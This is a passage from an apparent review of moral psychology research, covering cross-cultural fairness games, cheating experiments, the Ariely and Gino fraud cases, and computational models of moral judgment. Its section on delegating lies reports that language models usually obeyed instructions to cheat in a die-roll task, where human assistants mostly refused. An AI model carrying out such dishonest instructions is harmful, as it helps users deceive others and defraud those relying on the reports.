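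The preferences people express depend on how they are asked. A forced choice shows which features affect people's decisions, and these may include biases they would reject on reflection. A policy question shows what people would endorse, though the wording can influence their answers. So the Moral Machine provides good evidence that people in most countries are drawn to saving the young, but not that they want cars to act on this preference. The distinction matters because researchers have since used the Moral Machine data to build models of moral judgment.

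### Three games about fairness

Economists study fairness by giving people real money to divide. In each of the three most common games, player A receives $100.

In the ultimatum game, player A offers part of $100 to player B, who can accept or reject the offer. If A offers $20 and B accepts, A keeps $80. If B rejects it, both get nothing. If B cared only about money, B would accept any offer above zero, so A could offer almost nothing.

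In the dictator game, B cannot reject the split. If A gives $20, A keeps $80. Since A does not risk rejection, a gift in this game is better evidence of generosity than an offer in the ultimatum game.

In the third-party punishment game, A divides the money in the same way, and a third player, C, has $50. C can pay $10 to take $30 away from A. If A gives B $20 and C does nothing, A, B and C end with $80, $20 and $50. If C punishes A, they end with $50, $20 and $40. C loses money and B gains none, so C's only motive seems to be disapproval of what A did.

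In 2005 Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists published results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga in the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Students in industrialized countries usually offer between 40 and 50 percent. The Machiguenga rejected almost none of the low offers, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half. People in every society behaved, on the whole, as if they cared about more than money.

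Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation in offers. With only 15 societies, a few unusual ones could strongly influence this pattern.

A 2010 study by Henrich and a larger team used stricter methods, again in 15 populations. They measured market integration as the share of calories a household bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in more market-integrated communities made more equal offers. Christians and Muslims offered more in the dictator and ultimatum games than followers of local religions, and larger communities punished unequal offers more. The researchers argue that markets and world religions spread norms for treating strangers fairly, which let societies grow beyond networks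 of kin and friends. The data fit this account but can't show that markets came first, because people who already dealt fairly with strangers may have found it easier to trade.

In surveys of far larger populations, Cappelen and colleagues measured a related trait, universalism, or how equally people extend generosity to strangers and to members of their own groups. People in more universalist countries also trusted a wider range of others.

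### Punishing generous players

In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported a difference that offers alone would not reveal. They had students in 16 cities play a game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor. If three players put in everything and the fourth put in nothing, all four received 24 tokens from the pool, and the fourth also kept their 20. The players then saw what the others had contributed, and could pay one token to take three away from another player.

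Students in all the cities punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Athens, Riyadh and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. In others, such as Boston and Copenhagen, this was rare. This difference had large consequences. When students could punish each other, they contributed an average of 18 tokens in Boston but fewer than six in Athens.

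Punishment of generous players was more common in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law. Some of it may have been revenge, because players who had lost tokens for contributing little could guess that the high contributors were responsible. If so, students in Athens and Boston may have agreed on what a fair contribution was but disagreed on whether other students had the right to enforce it. The game can't show whether this is true, because it records only what people did, not what they thought was right.

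### Luck, merit and inequality

Most cross-cultural games test whether people share equally, but many people think some unequal divisions are fair. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to decide, as neutral judges, how to divide pay between two real workers. One worker had received six dollars and the other nothing, and the participant could redistribute the money or leave it alone (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*).

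The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions. In the first, a lottery decided which worker got the money. In the second, the money went to the better performer. The third also used a lottery, but redistributing the money reduced the total. Comparing the first two versions shows how much the source of the inequality matters, and comparing the first and third shows how much the cost of redistribution matters.

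Across the world, people accepted more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck, and the source of inequality mattered substantially more to them than the cost of redistribution. The researchers distinguish three views of fairness. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance but not inequality that reflects luck, libertarians accept both, and egalitarians accept neither. Meritocrats were most common in the West, but many countries had substantial numbers of libertarians and egalitarians. Countries differed mainly in whether people accepted inequality caused by luck. According to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's September 2026 announcement of the paper's journal publication, most people in China and India opposed redistributing money that a worker had won by chance.

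An earlier review by the same team, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), reports that richer people are also more meritocratic than poorer people within the same country. This suggests that the differences between countries are partly due to wealth, not only culture. Almås says her group will study whether religious beliefs help explain the differences. People who think fortune is deserved or destined, for instance, may not see a lottery win as arbitrary.

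Adults in different societies also disagree about fairness between children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalize payments between two children who had done the same task, when only one had received a reward. Norwegians were much more inclined to do so.

People's beliefs about how the economy works also affect their politics. Two people who both reject inequality based on luck may still disagree about taxing the rich, because only one of them believes the rich earned their money. Worldwide, participants thought luck plays a greater role than merit in producing inequality.

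### Whether games measure norms

Baumard and Sperber (2010) argue in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that the results of economic games may vary because people interpret the situation differently, rather than because of deep psychological differences. Suppose a Machiguenga farmer in an economic game offers a stranger 15 percent of the money. He may think this is fair, or he may see the game as having nothing to do with fairness, because he shares food with relatives every day but has no rule for dividing a visitor's cash with someone he can't identify.

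Everyday customs may shape how people play economic games. When researchers explained a game about contributing to a common pool to the Orma in Kenya, the players called it "harambee", after the collections that Kenyan villages hold for projects such as schools. In Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift can put the receiver under an obligation, which may be why the Au and Gnau turned down generous offers.

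In 2007 Lee Cronk tested whether Maasai men in Kenya would play a game differently depending on how they interpreted it. In the game, one man sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Cronk told half of the men that it was an *osotua* game, after a Maasai relationship in which people give when a partner is in need. These men sent less and expected less back. They seem to have seen the payment as a gift limited by need rather than an investment. All the men came from one culture, so a difference in values between societies can't explain the result.

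Behavior in games may also predict little about everyday generosity. In 2008, Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking found that Tsimane people in Bolivia who were more generous in games were not consistently more generous in daily life.

The games are still informative. People who see a game as a harambee are applying a norm to it, and a society's norms partly determine which interpretation comes to mind. The games show how people treat an anonymous person when money is at stake, a situation that is common in cities but rare in villages where everyone knows everyone. The link with market integration therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that people who often buy food from strangers have rules for dealing with strangers and bring them to the game, not that market societies are fairer. Almås's experiment is less open to this objection because participants judged other people's pay and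 had nothing to gain or lose, but a person's view of a six-dollar lottery may not match their view of inherited wealth.

### Shared principles and different weights

Most of the differences in these studies are in how much weight people give a consideration, not in whether they recognize it. Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in every cluster, people in 42 countries put the three trolley cases in the same order, and most countries in the Moral Machine data leaned toward sparing the same groups. The main exception is inequality caused by luck. Someone who thinks a lottery winner should keep everything rejects the meritocrat's principle rather than giving it slightly less weight. But people who reject the principle and people who accept it live in the same countries, so even here societies differ mostly in how many of their members hold each view.

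It is also hard to tell whether a society gives a moral consideration little weight or excludes it on principle. Barrett's ten-society study, for example, couldn't show whether the agent's intention counted for little or for nothing among the Himba and on Yasawa.

The design of these studies makes them more likely to find that societies differ only in how much weight they give each principle. Greene's group had found the effects of personal force and intention in Americans before anyone tested for those effects in 45 countries, and the Moral Machine's researchers chose its nine comparisons. Such studies can show that a society gives less weight to a principle the researchers included, but they can't reveal one the researchers left out. They would have missed the Brahmin rule against a son cutting his hair after his father's death, which Shweder's team found because they asked about practices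 that mattered in the Indian town.

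## The gap between moral judgment and behavior, and fraud in its study

The economic games measure what people do with money, and most studies of moral judgment measure what people call right or wrong. Neither shows whether people break rules they accept. Even the mouse experiment, which gave people a real choice, didn't measure whether they thought that choice was right. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Batson began asking people both to act and to judge the act.

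Batson had each of 20 students assign one task to themselves and another to a second student, who did not exist. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The participants believed the second student would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. Sixteen gave themselves the task with the raffle tickets, although only one of the 20 thought this was the most moral way to assign the tasks.

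In the next experiment, the researchers supplied a coin, and the instructions added that most people think it fairest to give both students an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten still gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed the result of the flip, an outcome this lopsided would occur only about once in a hundred experiments. Participants who flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't flip rated theirs.

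Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning that people want to appear moral, even to themselves, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In a later version he labeled the sides of the coin so that the result was clear, and most of those who flipped still got the better task. But when participants sat facing a mirror, which tends to make people compare themselves with their own standards, only half of those who flipped got the better task. Batson inferred that people normally avoid making this comparison. The groups were small, though, and a student who sincerely intended to be fair but gave in after losing the toss would have turned in the same answer sheet as one who only wanted to seem fair.

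### Detecting cheating without catching anyone

Batson could tell that some students had ignored the coin, but not which ones. In 2013 Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi used the same approach with a die, asking 389 students in Switzerland to roll it in private and report the number. A report of one to five paid that many francs, and a six paid nothing.

If everyone had been honest, each number would have made up about 17 percent of the reports, but 35 percent of participants reported a five and only 6.4 percent reported a six. Nobody has a reason to claim a six falsely, so the sixes must have come from honest people. Since honest people roll a six only one time in six, the researchers multiplied by six to estimate that nearly four in ten participants were honest. A similar calculation suggests that about a fifth would have reported a five whatever they rolled, though no individual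 report shows that the person who made it lied.

Fours were also too common, at 27 percent. Some people who rolled a low number evidently lied but didn't claim the maximum. They may have wanted to look honest to the researchers, or to feel fairly honest themselves.

Another common test is the matrix task, in which people search grids of numbers for two that add up to exactly 10. The experimenter checks the answers of one group, while members of the other group shred their sheets and report their own scores. If the checked group averages three correct answers and the self-reporting group reports an average of four, the self-reporting group has exaggerated by about one answer per person.

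In 2019 Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig combined 565 experiments, covering 44,050 choices, that used die-roll tasks, matrix tasks, coin flips or games in which one player can mislead another. About as many people lied in die-roll tasks as in matrix tasks, but those who lied about dice lied by more. Dishonesty was more common in the laboratory than in the field, and it varied with the size of the reward and people's age and gender. They found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure, so the exact rates are uncertain. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond separately analyzed 90 studies and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

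### Cheating and still feeling honest

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Their theory, called self-concept maintenance, predicts that people will cheat less when something draws their attention to their moral standards, and more when they can easily excuse the act.

In their best-known experiment, participants recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then did the matrix task. Among participants who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer correct answers than those who had recalled books (d = 0.48), and about as many as participants who couldn't cheat.

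In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more correct answers than those who had recalled books, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. This rules out an effect close to the original size. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that doubts about whether the 2008 paper's results replicate led the journal to add an expression of concern, a formal warning short of retraction, in 2024.

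The failure removes the main evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating, but people could still limit their cheating to protect their self-image. Alain Cohn and colleagues found better support for that idea in 2019, when they handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 percent of the time when it held about $13. Someone who cared only about money would be less likely to return the wallet with cash in it. Keeping cash may feel more like stealing than failing to return an empty wallet does. Staff also returned wallets more often when they contained a key, which was useful only to the owner, so concern for the owner mattered too.

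### Ethicists and their students

If people break their own rules because they don't think hard enough about them, professional ethicists should behave better than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by asking ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields at American universities about matters such as voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers against voting records and the professors' replies to emails the researchers had sent them.

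The ethicists behaved no better overall. The gap was clearest for meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a rate similar to the other groups'. Schwitzgebel suggests that many people aim to be about as good as those around them. On this account, an ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong can keep eating it because her colleagues do.

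Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists generally behaved no better than other professors. The exception was eating meat, which the ethicists disapproved of more and reported doing less.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer then ran an experiment that assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent. In the charity group, it stayed at 52 percent.

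The receipts are better evidence than the professors' reports of their own meals, although the receipts don't show what students ate elsewhere. The experiment also can't show whether the argument, the video or the discussion made the difference. A later study by the same group found a similar decline whether or not students saw a film of factory farms, and no decline among 226 students who did not have the lesson. The results for professors and students are compatible, because a lesson about one daily choice could affect that choice even if years of studying ethics don't make a person better in general.

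### Delegating the lie

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people cheat more when a machine does the reporting for them. Their 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants in total, used a version of the die-roll task. About 95 percent of people who reported the numbers themselves were honest. More people cheated when they wrote an explicit rule for the machine, such as "if the die shows two, report two". When they only set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 80 percent chose settings that led to at least some dishonest reports.

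This resembles Batson's coin. A person who sets the dial toward profit gets the benefit of a lie without telling one or asking for one. Vagueness seems to matter more than the machine, because when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently request more cheating from a language model than from a human assistant. But the human assistants refused most instructions to cheat fully, while the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually obeyed. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced the models' obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models date from 2024, so their rates of obedience are weak evidence about current ones.

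### Moral licensing

Many psychologists have also thought that people behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned permission, an effect called moral licensing. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, people who had written about themselves using words such as "generous" then offered an average of $1.07 to charity, while people who had used neutral words offered $2.71. Irene Blanken and colleagues later tried three times to replicate findings from that paper and failed.

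In 2015 Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of licensing and found an average d of 0.31. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed this evidence in 2019 with two corrections for publication bias. One gave a d of 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Like the cleanliness experiments, the original studies were too small to show whether a modest effect exists. They averaged about 80 people each, but detecting a d of 0.18 reliably takes nearly 500 people per group.

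### Signing at the top

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top, before they start, instead of at the bottom. Two of their experiments took place in the laboratory. In the third, an insurance company asked customers to report their cars' odometer readings, which drivers have a reason to understate because higher mileage can mean higher premiums. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

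The five authors and two colleagues reported in 2020 that they could not replicate the effect of signing first. They found no effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct repetition of one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. They also noticed that the two groups of drivers in the insurance study had very different odometer readings before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented. According to The Duke Chronicle (2021), Bazerman said that the journal then raised the possibility of retraction, which he and Shu favored and the other three did not.

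The 2020 paper made the insurance data public. In August 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, behavioral scientists who run the blog Data Colada, published an analysis based on a tip from anonymous researchers. They concluded that someone had fabricated data. The evidence included:

- Mileage. Most people drive a moderate distance in a year, and few drive very little or a great deal. In the file, as many cars had covered 1,000 miles as 10,000 or 50,000, and none had covered more than 50,000. A program that picks random numbers between zero and 50,000 would produce this pattern, but drivers wouldn't.
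- Rounding. People who copy down an odometer reading often round it to the nearest hundred or thousand. Many of the earlier readings in the file ended in zeros, but the readings from the experiment did so no more often than chance would predict.
- Fonts. Half of the earlier readings were in one font and half in another. Almost every car in the second font had a near-twin in the first, with a reading that differed by less than 1,000 miles. This suggests that someone had copied the rows and added a small random number to each.

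The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Two years later the insurer, The Hartford, said it had sent Ariely data on about 3,700 policies, whereas the paper reported more than 13,000 (Fountain, 2023, *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*). The company believed that someone had manipulated its data and added invented data to it.

### Francesca Gino

In June 2023 Data Colada accused Gino, a Harvard Business School professor, of tampering with data in four papers. One was the signing paper, where the accusation concerned a laboratory experiment in which participants filled in a tax form, not the insurance data. The experiment's spreadsheet was sorted by group and participant number except for a few rows, and those rows strongly supported the hypothesis. Excel files record the order in which to calculate formulas, and this record suggested that someone had moved the rows from one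 group to the other. The Atlantic's *An Unsettling Hint at How Much Fraud Could Exist in Science* (2023) noted that two experts on dishonesty were now separately accused of tampering with data for the same paper.

Harvard Business School began investigating Gino in 2021 and found that she had committed research misconduct. It put her on leave in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. She sued Harvard, her dean and the Data Colada bloggers for $25 million. *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that Judge Myong Joun had earlier dismissed her defamation claims because she is a public figure and hadn't proved malice.

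On November 2, 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims without a trial, deciding that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had broken its contract with Gino or acted unlawfully in the other ways she claimed. He wrote that "Harvard's decision had a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. He also found too little evidence that Harvard had discriminated against her because of her sex. He emphasized that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct, so that finding is Harvard's and not the court's.

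Later that month Gino asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim, arguing that he had deferred too much to Harvard (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). She also says that only one of the allegations fell within the six-year limit in Harvard's policy, and that forensic experts on both sides disagreed with the timeline of computer files Harvard used to support that allegation. Joun had not entered a final judgment by the end of November. Harvard is still suing Gino for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset to clear her name, and has asked the court to penalize her for allegedly destroying evidence.

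### Dan Ariely

Ariely, a professor at Duke University, was the only author who had dealt with the insurance company, The Hartford. He denies fabricating the data and says his involvement ended when he obtained the file. The Hartford's statement conflicts with his suggestion that the numbers came from the company, but nobody has publicly established who changed them. *Is Dan Ariely Telling the Truth?* (Bartlett, 2024) reports his account of a confidential Duke investigation, which he says faulted him for failing to check the findings and keep adequate records but found no evidence that he had fabricated data. Duke has declined to confirm that the investigation took place.

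In 2026 Ariely's data came under suspicion again, this time for a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination written with Klaus Wertenbroch. Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin had failed to replicate one of its experiments, and Hyndman still had files he received from Ariely's email address in 2006. In those files, 18 of the 20 people in one group had the same scores on all three tasks as another participant, according to Ynet's *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026). Data Colada concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated the data.

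Ariely had earlier argued that the files might not contain the actual data. But *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) reports that they reproduce all nine averages in the published figure for that experiment, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they were unrelated to it. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it on September 2, with Ariely's agreement. In *An Update* (Ariely, 2026), he accepts that the data contained "serious anomalies" but says he cannot explain them from his records or memory.

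### Findings that still stand

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's die-roll result doesn't depend on data from Gino or Ariely, and many other laboratories have found that people commonly cheat, but usually by much less than they could. Batson's coin experiments were small, but the larger dice studies make his main observation easier to believe. The evidence on ethicists comes from two surveys in different countries. The effect of the class on meat purchases is less certain because the evidence comes from a few courses at one university.

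Asking people to commit to honesty in advance can also reduce cheating, even though moving a signature to the top of a form did not. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths with 21,506 British and American participants, who reported their income in a game where they could keep more real money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths increased compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved the amount of evasion. The effect depended on the wording, and the experts the researchers consulted did not correctly predict which oaths would work best.

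## Computational models of moral judgment

The experts who couldn't predict which honesty oaths would work may have understood the psychology well, but a theory stated in words seldom predicts how large an effect will be. A computational model has to predict this, because it is a procedure that a computer could follow from the description of a case to a verdict. Process dissociation and the CNI model also use equations, but they estimate people's tendencies from their answers. Other models start with the case and are designed to produce the answer.

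### Rules about the structure of an act

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers know complex rules of grammar that they can't state, and that part of this knowledge is innate. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke asked about morality what Chomsky had asked about language, namely what the knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes this research program as a mixed account, in which culture shapes an innate core.

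In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously turn a story into a diagram of the act and then apply rules to the diagram.

1. List what the agent does and what it causes, in order.
2. Mark each effect as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
3. Assume that the agent is aiming at the good effect. Anything on the path to that effect is a means, and any other effect is a side effect.
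4. Look for homicide or battery, which is harmful contact without consent.
5. Forbid the act if the battery or homicide is a means. If it is a side effect, permit the act as long as the good outweighs the bad and no less harmful option exists.

In the footbridge case, the path runs from the push to the man's fall, the trolley hitting him, the trolley stopping and the five people surviving. The battery is on the path, so the rules forbid the act. In the switch case, the path runs from the switch to the trolley turning and the five people surviving. The trolley also hits the man on the side track, but that battery is on a separate branch, so the rules permit the act.

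The theory explains why most people in Cushman, Young and Hauser's study judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect but couldn't say why. It also fits the finding that intention mattered in every cluster of the 45-country trolley study, although children everywhere could also learn such a rule. Its main weakness is that it only classifies acts as permitted or forbidden. It forbids the sacrifice in the loop case, although most visitors to the Moral Machine website approved of it.

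### Working out what the agent intended

Mikhail's rules assume that the agent means well. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that infers the agent's intention from the agent's actions.

One model represents a choice as an influence diagram, which links the decision to the events that depend on it and to the value the agent places on them. The model finds the agent's best choice, then checks whether that choice changes when events are removed from the diagram. Suppose the agent can throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If the man is removed, the agent would still throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. If the five are removed, the agent would leave the switch alone, so saving them is intended. In the loop case, the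 side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Removing the collision changes the choice but removing the man's death doesn't, so the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him.

An observer doesn't know what the agent values, so the procedure starts with many possible agents. A few want people dead, and some care more about family than about strangers. The procedure discards those who would have acted differently from the real agent and examines what the rest intended. This is a way of applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence.

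Let p be the resulting probability that the agent intended harm, and d the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The model calculates how likely people are to call the act permissible:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p)))

B = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3d))

Permissible = 0.8A + 0.2B

Suppose someone turns a trolley from five people toward one, and observers think there is a 10 percent chance that he wanted to kill. Then A is 0.80, B is 0.77, and the answer is about 0.80. If he turns it from one person toward five and observers put the chance at 60 percent, the answer falls to 0.13.

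The researchers tested the model on 100 people, who read about a man named Hank throwing a switch. Across 11 versions of the story, each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother. Participants thought it wrong to kill two strangers to save one, and tended to infer that Hank wanted to kill them. When he killed two strangers to save his brother, participants found this more acceptable and inferred that he put loved ones first. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97.

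That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted the model's settings to these same answers, and averages hide disagreement between people. Still, unlike Mikhail's rules, the model can treat the same act differently depending on what it reveals about the person.

### Learning that an act is bad

Pushing a man to his death may feel wrong before anyone has thought about intentions. Cushman (2013) explains this with two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines learn from reward and punishment. One method plans by imagining the outcomes of each option and choosing the best. The other, called model-free learning, stores a value for each act and updates it after each experience:

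Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the act's current value, r is the reward or punishment that follows, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a boy starts with no feelings about hitting (Q = 0), each scolding counts as −10 and α is 0.3. After one scolding Q is −3, after two it is −5.1 and after three it is about −6.6. Q does not represent why hitting is bad. The value can also spread to earlier steps, so that raising a fist begins to feel bad too.

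A planner in the footbridge case would compare five lives with one and push. Model-free learning would assign a bad value to pushing, whatever the outcome, but little or no bad value to throwing a switch. Some rats show the same separation of act from outcome when they learn to press a lever for food and keep pressing it after they are too full to eat.

Cushman cites an experiment in which people performed pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Their blood vessels narrowed more than when they watched someone else do the same thing, which is a sign of aversion. Since they knew nobody would get hurt, they seemed to be reacting to the act itself. In another study, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife gave fewer utilitarian answers to dilemmas, even two years later. Their answers were related weakly or not at all to how upset they said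 they would be to see a football player break his leg.

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) analyzed the choices of 36 people who picked between pictures to avoid electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Each first choice usually led to one of two colored zones but sometimes, by chance, to the other, where a second choice produced a shock or no shock. A planner considers whether the first choice led to its usual zone, while a model-free learner avoids a first choice that ended in a shock. The estimated weight on planning was 0.55 when the shocks were for the participants themselves and 0.45 when they were for a stranger. The difference is modest, and the task measured how people learn to avoid harm, not what they judge to be wrong.

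Cushman's model has trouble explaining why some bad feelings become moral and others don't. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns to avoid it without concluding that touching it is immoral. The model also implies that people with different histories of punishment should make different moral judgments, but there is little evidence on this. Cushman allows that people can also learn an act's value from advice or by watching others, so someone could learn a negative value for pushing people without having been punished for it.

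### Trading money against pain

The models so far assign values to lives or acts without measuring what anyone would give up for them. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, did measure this. Participants chose between a smaller sum with fewer electric shocks and a larger sum with more. The shocks went either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger, but the money was always theirs. The researchers describe the value of the more harmful option as

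V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the added money, Δs is the added shocks and κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion. At κ = 0 a person accepts any number of shocks for more money, and near κ = 1 they give up a great deal to avoid a single one.

For 5 units of money and 10 shocks, someone with a κ of 0.3 gets V = 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 and tends to accept. Someone with a κ of 0.4 gets V = 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 and tends to refuse. V is zero at a κ of one-third. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, a second equation turns V into a probability of accepting, which is 50 percent when V is zero.

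People were more averse to harming strangers than to harming themselves. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, they gave up an average of 20 pence per shock to spare themselves and 40 pence to spare a stranger. They wanted 30 pence for each extra shock to themselves and 50 pence for each extra shock to a stranger. A fuller version of the model gives extra weight to losses, which allows for people wanting more money to add a shock than they would give up to prevent one. It correctly predicted 84 and 85 percent of choices in two later experiments, according to *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*.

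The equation doesn't show whether people mind a stranger's pain more than their own or value money less when they get it by hurting someone. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a brain-scanning study that favors the second explanation. In people who were especially reluctant to harm others, a brain area that responds to reward reacted less to money earned from a stranger's shocks. Activity in areas linked to pain did not predict this reluctance. Participants also judged other people's choices with a similar calculation, assigning more blame for more shocks and less when the profit was larger.

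Volz and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated the finding that people are more reluctant to harm strangers than themselves. They also tested trade-offs between one person's gain and another's pain, and concluded that people are altruistic but biased toward themselves. Someone may refuse to profit from a stranger's pain and still be unwilling to suffer for a stranger's profit. A single κ for "others" would not capture this difference.

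### What if everyone felt free to do it

Some acts seem wrong although they hurt nobody and no rule forbids them. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people judge such acts by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone actually did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one is acceptable under the proposed test because few people do so even when everyone feels free to.

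In the researchers' main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook allows each user to catch more. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm. If more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook. The model compares the total benefit if nobody uses it, U(0), with the total if everyone who wants to does, U(n):

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here τ (tau) sets how strongly the difference affects the verdict, and β (beta) is a general leaning toward approval or disapproval. Suppose each vacationer normally catches one fish a day, the hook adds one more, τ is 0.5 and β is zero. If two people want the hook, U(0) is 20 and U(2) is 22, so the probability is 0.73. If ten want it, U(10) is zero and the probability is close to zero. A model based only on the effect of John's own hook would give 0.62 in both cases.

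In the first study, 77 percent of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why such acts are wrong, compared with 20 percent for an explanation based on harm. Accepting an explanation doesn't show that it produced the verdict, as the research on dumbfounding made clear. The later studies are stronger evidence because they varied how many people wanted the hook, while participants were told that the others wouldn't use it. The number still affected people's judgments of John, which contradicts models based only on existing rules or on actual outcomes. MIT News reports that children as young as four reason this way. The researchers claim only that people judge by universalizing in cases like this, not that they usually do.

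Universalization is close to contractualism, the family of ethical theories that judge acts by principles people could agree on. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) points out that contractualism has been almost absent from moral psychology, which has concentrated on rules and outcomes. Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Cushman have since proposed resource-rational contractualism. In this theory, people aim for what everyone affected would agree to, but working that out takes time and information, so they often use methods that require less of both.

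Suppose a film crew offers Ana £10,000 if she lets them repaint her neighbor's mailbox while he is away. A rule against damaging other people's property settles most such questions. But Ana might imagine bargaining with him, conclude that he would happily accept half the money, and say yes. Psychologists call this virtual bargaining. The theory explains why people make exceptions to rules, but it is hard to test unless researchers specify in advance when people will follow a rule and when they will bargain. *How do People Universalize?* begins to address this problem by comparing simulations of what would happen if everyone stopped respecting a queue, ranging from quick heuristics to more thorough planning.

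### Models fitted to large sets of choices

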